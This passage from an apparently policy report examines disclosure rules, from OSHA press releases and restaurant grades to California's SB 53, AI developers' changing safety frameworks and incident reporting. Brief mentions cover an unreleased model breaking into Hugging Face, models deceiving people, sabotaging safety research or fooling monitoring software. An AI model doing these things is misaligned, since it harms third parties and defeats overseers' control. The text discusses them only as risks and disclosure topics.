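Officials can also publicise only the worst offenders. In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so employers had no obvious way to aim for a fine just below it.

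*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared what happened after fines just above and just below the cutoff, where workplaces should be much alike except for the publicity. It looked mainly at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres of those fined, whose managers were likely to see the story and fear being next.

The regional offices did not follow the rule strictly, and a fine above the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Inspectors who later visited neighbouring workplaces found an average of 0.40 fewer violations if the original fine had been above the cutoff. If the press releases caused that whole difference, each release led to 0.40 ÷ 0.24, or about 1.7, fewer violations per inspection, a 73% fall from the usual 2.3. Among workplaces within 50 kilometres, the fall was 0.66 violations, or about 30%.

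Both estimates are imprecise. The standard error in Johnson's online appendix implies a range of roughly 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations for the nearest workplaces, and the top of that range exceeds the number of violations that could have been removed. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does, but the figure in the paper's 2017 draft was 40 or more. Any such figure depends on how many neighbouring workplaces respond and how much an ordinary inspection achieves.

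The evidence is weaker for the publicised workplaces. Those with fines just above the cutoff had 1.4 fewer violations at later inspections than those just below it. When Johnson left out inspections that followed a complaint, referral or accident, which publicity might affect, the difference shrank to 0.64 and was no longer statistically significant. So most of the benefit may come from companies that never appear in the news. These companies also fixed more than the faults they had read about, since their violations of other safety standards fell by the same number.

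The effect also depended on how many of a county's inspected workplaces had unions. Where few did, a press release made no measurable difference to workplaces within 10 kilometres, but in more unionised counties it led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection. Johnson concludes that employers improved safety to avoid costly responses from workers, such as demands for higher pay or safer conditions.

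### Mine safety in financial reports

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a provision in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law about banks. It required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial-markets regulator, to include their mines' safety violations in their financial reports. They also had to announce any "imminent danger order", which inspectors issue when they find an urgent hazard, within four business days. Both requirements applied even if the violation was too small to matter to investors.

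Anyone could already look up the violations on the mine-safety regulator's website, so the rule shows what happens when existing information is put where more people will notice it. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to follow the rule with 23,533 whose owners did not. At the mines covered by the rule, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, relative to the other mines. The two groups had followed similar trends over the previous decade.

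Inspectors decide what to cite, and some may have become more lenient once a serious citation had to appear in the owner's accounts. If they had reclassified serious violations as minor ones, minor citations should have risen, but Christensen and colleagues found no sign of this. The fall in injuries also suggests that the mines became safer, although mine operators report injuries themselves.

The improvement had a cost. In coal mines, the only ones with good production data, output per hour of work fell compared with the other mines. The paper's summary calls this a 0.9% fall in productivity, but the body of the paper says it raised labour costs by 0.9% of revenue. The second is a much heavier burden, because wages are only part of a mine's revenue. The study doesn't estimate the monetary value of the injuries avoided, so it doesn't settle whether the rule was worth its cost.

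Shareholders may have contributed to the change. When a company announced an imminent danger order, its shares fell by an average of 0.41%, and mutual funds reduced their holdings. Funds that advertised socially responsible investment sold the most. But *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures*, a separate study of coal companies, found no market reaction to the safety disclosures. Another possible explanation is that senior managers have to certify their company's financial reports, so the rule put safety records in front of people who might otherwise not have read them.

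### When the figures improve and the results do not

Around 1990, New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, and Pennsylvania soon did the same. The states adjusted the rates for how ill each hospital's patients were, but surgeons can often see risks that the adjustment misses. In an invented example, a hospital operates on 80 patients with a 1% risk of death and 20 with a 10% risk, so its expected death rate is 2.8%. If it turns away ten of the high-risk patients, that rate falls to 2%. But if those ten have a 20% risk of death without surgery, the expected number of deaths among all 100 patients rises from 2.8 to 3.8.

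Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this behaviour among elderly patients. They compared the two states with the rest of the country. They included patients who might have needed surgery as well as those who had it, because studying only surgical patients would have missed the people hospitals turned away. They found that hospitals and surgeons did select healthier patients. The report cards also helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but overall they led to higher spending and worse health, especially for sicker patients. The study covers only the early years, and hospitals may have adapted later.

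Los Angeles County's restaurant grades were for years a popular example of successful disclosure. From 1998, restaurants had to display the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Phillip Leslie and Ginger Jin found that inspection scores rose and customers responded to the grades, and estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

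Later research undermined the estimated effect on illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used better records and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state just before grading began. Illness fell as the outbreak passed. The same method showed a similar fall in other southern counties, which had not changed their grading.

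The higher scores may also partly reflect lenient inspectors. Jin and Leslie found that inspectors more often gave scores just above the boundary between two grades once customers could see the result. An inspector who thinks a kitchen deserves 89 points may write 90 to give the owner an A. Grading may still have made some kitchens cleaner, but a higher average score cannot show how much.

Disclosure rules for sesame made some foods more dangerous to people with sesame allergies, the group they were supposed to protect. Since January 2023, US law has treated sesame as a major allergen, so manufacturers must declare it as an ingredient and prevent it from getting into other foods by accident. Keeping stray seeds out of a shared bakery is expensive, and a "may contain" warning does not excuse a manufacturer from trying. Some companies found it cheaper to add a little sesame flour to bread that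 previously had none, and then declare it. The restaurant chain Olive Garden did this with its breadsticks.

Other products listed sesame on their labels but did not contain it. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned Bimbo Bakeries, a large bread maker, about labels that named allergens missing from the recipe. Companies that added sesame flour could fully comply with the labelling law, yet people with sesame allergies lost foods they had eaten safely for years. The evidence is mostly company statements and news reports, so it does not show how common the practice became.

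### What separates the successes from the failures

| Rule | What people could see | Who could act on it | Who produced the data | An easy way to look better | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics inventory | Quantity of each chemical released | State governments, perhaps investors | The plants | Change the estimate, or move dirty work to a supplier | Large reported fall, partly due to other rules |
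| Drinking-water reports | Violations of legal standards | Customers and the supplier's own managers | The suppliers | Choose samples carefully | Violations down by about a third |
| Safety press releases | Large fines | Workers, especially in unions | Government inspectors | None obvious, since the cutoff was secret | Violations at close neighbours down by 73%; no effect where unions were weak |
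| Mine-safety reports | Citations and danger orders | Investors and senior managers | Government inspectors | Persuade inspectors to be lenient | Citations down 11%, injuries down 13% |
| Heart-surgery report cards | Adjusted death rates | Patients and their doctors | Hospitals, with state adjustments | Turn away very sick patients | Worse health for sicker patients |
| Restaurant grades | A letter in the window | Diners | Government inspectors | Get a borderline score rounded up | Higher scores, but no reliable fall in illness |
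| Sesame labels | Whether a food contains sesame | People with allergies | Food companies | Add sesame and declare it | Some safe foods disappeared |

Disclosure rules seem to work better when the measure is simple, the audience can act on it, the data are independent and there is little room for gaming. But a rule can meet most of these conditions and still disappoint. Restaurant grades did, although they were very simple, came from government inspectors and reached customers at the door. Results also depend on whether the easiest way to improve the published figure is to reduce the harm. A mine owner can get fewer citations by repairing the ventilation, but a surgeon can lower their death rate by refusing dying patients, which is easier than becoming a better surgeon.

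The strongest results also come from rules that publicised violations of existing safety standards. Water suppliers already had to meet legal limits, and inspectors could already fine factories and mines. The toxics inventory set no limits of its own, and researchers have the most trouble separating its effect from that of other regulations. Bennear and Olmstead say that water disclosure complemented the existing standards and did not replace them. So the evidence is much better for adding disclosure to safety standards than for using disclosure alone.

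### How far AI shares these conditions

SB 53 is closer to the toxics inventory in this respect, because it sets no minimum level of safety. An official could check whether a developer had followed its own framework, but a list of broken promises would partly reflect how much each developer had promised, so two developers with equally dangerous models could have different records.

AI also lacks a measure as clear as a bacteria test, whose result a water supplier and its critics can both understand. A developer may report that a model failed to help a novice make a weapon, but that result depends on the novice, the time allowed and which safeguards were switched on. Regulators could more easily check simple facts, such as whether the company ran a test before release or published its report on time. These facts are useful, but a company could do better on all of them without making its model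 safer.

Some audiences have the power to respond to what AI developers disclose. AI engineers are expensive to replace, which may give them some of the bargaining power that unions gave workers in Johnson's study. But unlike unsafe factories, which harm their own workers, unsafe AI would mostly harm strangers, and delay might reduce the value of the engineers' shares. Investors could respond as some mutual funds did to mine-safety orders, but a safety lapse in one model may hardly affect a large technology company's share price. The water studies are more encouraging, because suppliers improved even though customers could not switch. If compiling the reports improved the suppliers' procedures, a developer might also learn something from writing down how it decides that a model is safe.

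There is little independent data about AI, because developers run most of the important tests themselves and there is no equivalent of the OSHA inspector who visits and issues citations. An experiment with factory auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that outside auditors can help if they don't depend on the company's goodwill.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Ho, who led the restaurant reanalysis, uses food labels to show how badly a disclosure rule can work when compliance isn't checked. In 1994 the FDA randomly sampled foods and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the US Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, later stopped this random sampling. The paper identifies the same weakness in AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to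 publish summaries of their training data. The penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, but admitting to the use of copyrighted or personal data may bring a much more expensive lawsuit, so a developer may be better off breaking the law than obeying it.

Developers have many ways to game disclosure rules. They could choose easy tests, word a safety framework loosely, or change which cases count, as the hospitals did. SB 53's public reports cover only released models, so a company that keeps its riskiest model for internal use will have a better public record. Developers could also do the equivalent of adding sesame by warning that every new model might be dangerous. That would be easier than finding out which ones are, and readers would learn almost nothing from it.

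There are so few frontier developers that a journalist or an official can read every safety framework, which nobody could do for 46,000 water reports. Cohen says that environmental managers watched their competitors' disclosures closely to see how their own company ranked, and AI developers can easily do the same. News of one company's failure will also reach all of its rivals, wherever they are. But with so few companies, researchers can hardly repeat Johnson's comparison, which used 9,761 inspections of nearby workplaces. Any difference between two AI developers might come from their managers, their products or chance.

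Rare harms make the problem much worse. If ten developers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, one would happen every ten years on average. If a disclosure rule then cut the risk by 13%, as the mine rule did for injuries, researchers would need about 440 catastrophes before the rule and 385 after it to distinguish the fall from chance by the usual statistical standard. That would take almost 9,000 years. They will have to study more frequent events instead, such as near misses and failed safeguards, many of which will become known only if developers look for them and report what they find.

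## How have AI developers responded to having to publish their safety plans?

Catastrophes are too rare to show whether disclosure rules make AI safer, but developers often revise their published safety plans, and anyone can compare the versions. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Many already had one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve developers that had published such a policy before the act took effect. For these companies, the main change was that violating their own plan could now be illegal.

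### Keep the promise, or promise less

A penalty for breaking published promises encourages companies to keep the promises they make, but it also discourages them from making any. In a hypothetical example, two developers consider promising to hold back each new model until outside experts have tried and failed to defeat its safeguards. The promise would bring either company $50 million in extra business from cautious customers, but the delay would cost one developer $30 million and the other $80 million.

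If breaking the promise costs nothing and customers cannot tell, both developers make it and then break it. Now suppose that breaking it costs an average of $100 million in fines and lawsuits. The first developer gains $20 million by making the promise and keeping it, so it does. The second would lose $30 million, so it promises nothing. Customers can now tell the two companies apart, because only the one that will keep the promise makes it. A penalty of $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for one violation, would not change either company's behaviour.

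Vague wording can undo this result. Suppose a promise of "appropriate" testing brings in $25 million and is too vague for any court to find that a company broke it. Both developers will then choose the vague promise, including the one that would have kept the strict promise for a gain of $20 million. If customers distrust vague promises and pay only $10 million for them, that developer will return to the strict promise. So a larger penalty improves conduct only if someone also marks companies down for being vague.

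### Promises to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the best-known strict promise in the industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers commitments that depend on competitors.

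Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because risk is hard to measure. Its models now pass most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models appear before the results are ready. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that no company could achieve some of the later safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Semafor, quoting TIME, reported that an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

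Critics thought Anthropic had abandoned the promise just as it was about to become hard to keep. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers considered the commitments broken, and that some now saw all such commitments by AI companies as worthless. In Anthropic's defense, it announced the change openly. It says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

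Anthropic did not give SB 53 as a reason for dropping the commitment. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it argued that without it, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The law only partly prevents this, because developers must keep publishing but may promise less. Anthropic now publishes more, including a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals it will grade itself on. It calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and says the idea comes partly from the transparency laws it has supported.

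Anthropic also provides some of the best evidence that a published promise can work. It says its old policy pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it switched on in May 2025. This is the company's own account, and the promise was not legally binding at the time.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine companies. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. Meta's earlier Frontier AI Framework required it to stop developing a model at the "critical" level if it could not reduce the risk. In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the entry for that level is "Develop with Mitigations", although Meta still says it will continue only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.

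Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. Weak safeguards at one developer can therefore lower the standard that another has to meet.

This loosening began before SB 53 was finalized. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported in April that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. The law may have encouraged weaker promises since then, but competition had already given companies a reason to make them.

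### An alleged breach, and a separate plan for the law

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect and depended on the wording of OpenAI's safety plan. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that the plan required extra safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

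Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. OpenAI argued that the safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods, and that its tests had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the model's system card had clarified it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have settled the meaning before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked such autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range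 autonomy and relies on indirect tests.

The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. Whoever was right, the case shows how ambiguity can protect a company. OpenAI's plan was specific enough for an outsider to allege a breach, but its wording still let the company offer another reading after the release.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of frontier AI laws, and OpenAI names it as its official framework under SB 53. The older Preparedness Framework remains in use and covers practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic had made a similar split in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. Both developers attribute the change to the law.

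When the voluntary plan is separate from the legal framework, a developer can keep an ambitious goal in the plan without breaking SB 53 each time it falls short, so it has less reason to delete the goal. But the legal duty to comply then applies mainly to the more cautiously worded document. In OpenAI's legal framework, the decision on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold reflects "a holistic judgment", and most of the thresholds for loss of control are still "exploratory". A prosecutor would struggle to prove that OpenAI had breached either. The framework does restore manipulation as a risk category, though probably more because of the EU's Code than SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk leaves manipulation out.

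OpenAI gave other reasons for its next revision. In August, the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were becoming much more capable, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It announced this after concluding that its forthcoming Astra system might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity, and after another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it now writes safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough, and reviews each model before its staff may use it.

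### Longer plans with loose wording

The frameworks have grown in scope even where their promises have weakened. Version 3.1 of Google's framework, published in April 2026, added a lower set of thresholds so that Google would respond to some risks earlier, and raised the security standard for models that people could misuse. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, treats these as the two main changes, and both look like improvements. But Google may accept a lower level of security if it matches what other companies apply to similar models, and the framework assigns decisions to "the appropriate governance function" without naming one.

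Meta added loss of control to its list of catastrophic risks. It also promised to issue a report with each release and to give the authorities summaries of risks from internal use. xAI published a fuller framework too, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting xAI's danger thresholds to its release decisions. Without such a procedure, a company could accurately report that a model had crossed a threshold and still release it.

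| Developer | Before SB 53 took effect | Changes by late 2026 | Reason the developer gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Pause commitment dropped; regular risk reports; separate legal framework | Unclear thresholds, politics and safeguards no company can achieve alone; SB 53 for the legal framework |
| OpenAI | One Preparedness Framework | Separate legal framework; older plan under revision | California and EU law for the first; more capable models for the second |
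| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Earlier thresholds; higher security; more on internal use | None in its list of changes |
| Meta | Stop development at the critical level | Develop with safeguards; loss of control added | No specific reason |
| xAI | Risk framework published in 2025 | Fuller framework, with thresholds that don't bind | None reported |

The institute says that the five companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the laws influenced what the companies wrote about, but the companies may also have been responding to more dangerous models.

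### Scores and late system cards

Outside scores of developers' transparency show no general improvement. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on whether they disclosed 100 items of information, such as the sources of their training data. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI.

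Part of the fall comes from a change in method. The researchers rewrote the list of items in 2025 and added companies they had never scored. They also had to collect the information themselves for six of the thirteen companies, including Anthropic and xAI, and companies that prepare their own reports score much higher. But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy its training used. The index came out in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so it provides only a baseline for measuring the law's effect.

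Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. Unravelling, in which each company discloses more to avoid being mistaken for a worse one, appears to have stopped well short of full disclosure.

The AI Safety Index grades conduct as well as openness, and its July 2026 edition covers five months under SB 53.

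| Developer | Transparency score, change from 2024 to 2025 | Safety grade, December 2025 | Safety grade, July 2026 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −5 | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | −14 | C+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | −6 | C | C | B− |
| Meta | −29 | D | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | First scored in 2025 | D | F | D |

On the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, the three leading developers got better grades for sharing information than for safety overall. We would expect this pattern from a disclosure law, but also from voluntary publication, and these companies were already relatively open. The grades also average expert opinions, so a one-step change may mean little.

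System cards have often been late. In 2025, Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after people could first use the model, and xAI took about six weeks with Grok 4. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. Since January 2026, a large developer that publishes the card for a new frontier model late or not at all risks a penalty. The Midas Project's complaint in September about missing OpenAI risk assessments suggests that disputes over disclosure have continued under the new duty, but critics can now cite a specific law.

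### How published words create liability

SB 53's fine is small, but a published safety claim can also violate much older laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. For a first offence it usually seeks an order to change the company's conduct, and it can impose large fines if the company breaks that order. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

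State attorneys general enforce similar consumer-protection laws. Florida had sued OpenAI by June 2026 (*Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration*, Faegre Drinker, June 2026). Eight more states sued in October, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, October 2026). These suits concern everyday harms, but the same legal theory could apply to what a developer says about catastrophic risk.

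Honest statements create legal risk too. After the Hugging Face breach, fifteen attorneys general warned OpenAI in a letter that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told the company to preserve eleven categories of documents, including anything about its public statements. They took the facts of the breach mainly from news reports and Hugging Face's technical report, but they quoted OpenAI's statement to specify some of the documents it must keep and the tests it should stop running. None of the fifteen represents a state with a frontier AI disclosure law.

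California's attorney general has also reacted to developers' own statements. Cheng reports that Bonta scrutinized OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies issued safety warnings, and that he called the matter "all hands on deck". A company lawyer who reads the letter and the interview might well advise saying less. But hiding a breach that a victim has already found would probably harm the company more than admitting it.

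A stock-market listing further increases the legal risk of making false safety claims. A company that sells shares to the public for the first time must file a detailed description of its business and risks. Investors can sue if that document is materially misleading, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. After the listing, they can also sue over other public statements, including a safety framework, if they can show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about it. If a company worth $500 billion lost 5% of its value when a safety claim turned out to be false, its shareholders would lose $25 billion, and even a small fraction of that would far exceed SB 53's fine.

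Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have faced this risk for years. Anthropic was preparing for its own listing in November 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Securities law gives such companies good reason to state their risks fully. It does less to deter vague promises, because courts usually dismiss claims based on general boasts such as "we take safety seriously". Lawyers therefore tend to prefer long lists of risks and few measurable commitments.

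### Models that stay inside the company

SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer makes a new model available to third parties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This makes internal use slightly more attractive, but a company that expects to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from a release is unlikely to give that up to avoid writing a report. The rule could have more effect on timing. A developer with a worrying test result might keep using the model internally for several months before having to explain the result in public. No developer appears to have said that it did this, and a delay could benefit everyone if the developer used it to fix the problem.

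Tying the report to release can also lower its quality, because companies rush to release models and safety staff have to finish the report quickly. This timing may also encourage managers to treat release as the moment when danger begins, although thieves can steal an unreleased model, and a model its developer cannot control could sabotage research inside the company.

The developers' own frameworks similarly distinguish between external release and internal use. Google requires its safeguards against misuse to be adequate before an external release, but not before internal use. It does review internal uses that it considers high-risk, such as automating AI research, once a model crosses certain thresholds. OpenAI's legal framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around its overseers.

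*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code specifies what developers must reveal about internal use of their models. It proposes that they disclose what the models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards exist and who is in charge. For example, a developer would state how long its models work without human direction, what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and whether it has tested its models' ability to fool the software that monitors them.

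Answers to such questions could reveal trade secrets or embarrass the company. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that developers publish only summaries and send the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They suggest that developers report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They accept that this secrecy cannot remove all the reputational risk, because a regulator may dislike what it reads. Some disclosure already happens voluntarily. For example, Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model, including a large jump in hacking ability, before releasing it.

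A fixed reporting schedule removes the rush before a release, but staff might use a dangerous model for weeks before the next report is due. That delay is tolerable while each model is only a little more capable than the last, because the previous report still partly applies to the new model. If progress speeds up, companies have to report more often. A law could also require a public report on any internal model that is much more capable than the company's released ones and has been in use for several months. Officials would then need a reliable way to compare the capabilities of internal and released models.

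### The objections from cost and free speech

Opponents of disclosure laws argue that they favour large companies, because writing a safety framework costs roughly the same whatever a company's size. A compliance cost of $2 million a year, to take an invented figure, would be 20% of revenue for a company that earns $10 million but 0.02% for one that earns $10 billion. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 from mid-2025 records business opposition to the bill and a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare start-ups. Legislators responded by raising the threshold to $500 million in the final act. By September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* described the bill as a "very light-touch approach".

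The transparency scores also suggest that smaller companies can be open. AI21 Labs and Writer, which are far smaller than Google, were among the three highest scorers in 2025, and AI21 Labs had raised its score from 25 to 66 in two years. Both sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for such information, so they may gain more from openness than a company that serves the general public would.

The free-speech objection rests on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to make people or companies speak. Courts are fairly lenient when the government requires someone to state plain facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer's advertisements to mention costs that clients might have to pay. Courts are stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v.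 Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. xAI raised a similar objection in a lawsuit against AB 2013, California's law on training data.

SB 53 falls somewhere between these cases because it covers both plain facts, such as whether a developer ran a test, and questions that are partly matters of judgement, such as whether its model might contribute to 50 deaths. The law's defenders can reply that it concerns physical safety, prescribes no particular view and lets companies redact their secrets. But because a developer can choose the content of its safety framework, it can write one that it can hardly break. Requiring developers to publish the date, method and result of each test would leave less room for vagueness and would probably be easier to defend in court.

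## Do incident-reporting duties bring more reports, or less looking for trouble?

Unlike a safety framework, which sets out what a developer plans to do, an incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. Often nobody outside the company will know about it unless the company looks for it and reports it. Suppose that two developers each have 100 safety incidents a year. One monitors its models closely, notices 80 and reports them all. The other barely monitors, and notices and reports only 20. Both have obeyed the rule, but anyone comparing the totals will think the careful company is four times as dangerous.

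A duty to report incidents can discourage a company from searching its records, just as a duty to publish test results can discourage testing. But an incident has already happened, so somebody else may find it. Suppose a developer suspects that its logs contain one incident that nobody has noticed. Searching them would cost $1 million, and reporting the incident would cost another $10 million in lawsuits and lost business. If the developer doesn't search and an outsider finds the incident, the developer loses $30 million. Leaving aside the value of fixing the fault, searching lowers the developer's expected loss only if the chance of an outsider finding the incident is above 11/30, or about 37%.

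If the company can report in confidence, and this lowers the cost of reporting to $4 million, the search pays once that chance exceeds 17%. If the regulator also promises not to punish the company, and the cost falls to $2 million, the threshold drops to 10%. But other companies may never see a confidential report they could have learned from.

The reporting deadline usually runs from the day the company discovers the incident, so it never starts for a company that never looks. A short deadline gets help to victims sooner but makes reports less accurate. If companies must report only serious harm, they can search freely because they will rarely have to report what they find, but the government then learns of few problems before they cause a disaster.

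### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 they have sent their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts may phone a pilot with questions. They then permanently delete the pilot's name and add the report to a public database.

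Under the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46, the agency may still record a violation but will not fine or suspend a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was the pilot's first in five years. A pilot therefore gains most by reporting a mistake that the FAA might discover anyway, such as one a controller saw on radar.

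NASA receives roughly 100,000 aviation safety reports in a typical year and had collected about two million by the early 2020s. It warns readers not to use them to estimate how common a hazard is, because a rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that people are reporting more honestly. Flying became much safer over the decades in which NASA collected these reports, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, so nobody can say how much the reports contributed.

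The protection also goes to individuals, who lose little by admitting a mistake once they are safe from punishment. An AI developer that reports an incident could still lose customers, even if the government promised not to fine it.

### Nuclear plants that criticise each other in private

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 also had a precursor. Eighteen months earlier, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the plant's operators misread what was happening, much as Three Mile Island's operators later did. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to circulate warnings from such incidents.

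The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of engineers, including some from rival plants, to inspect and grade each plant about every two years. It does not publish the grades, but chief executives learn how their plants compare at a private meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

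Operators also report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which publishes most of what it receives. They must notify it of urgent events within one, four or eight hours, depending on the type, and send a written report on many events within 60 days. The failure of a safety system counts as an event even if nobody is hurt. The NRC stations inspectors at every plant, so an operator that hides an event runs a real risk of being caught.

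In 1980 a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year, and by the late 1990s it did so less than once. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was only partly responsible for this drop, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident, and unplanned shutdowns cost operators money.

INPO also gave some of its reports to the NRC on condition that the agency kept them private. A campaign group sued to see them, and in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) a federal appeals court let the agency withhold them. The court reasoned that companies might stop volunteering information if the government published it, but the ruling meant that people living near a plant had no right to read some of the frankest assessments of its safety.

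Neither system caught the next problem at Davis-Besse. In 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only about a centimetre of lining. The company had put off cleaning and inspecting the lid properly, and had overstated to the NRC how thorough its earlier inspections were. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million, and the company later paid $28 million to settle a criminal case. It had a reason not to look sooner, because inspecting the lid would have meant shutting the reactor down earlier.

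### Companies that lose personal data

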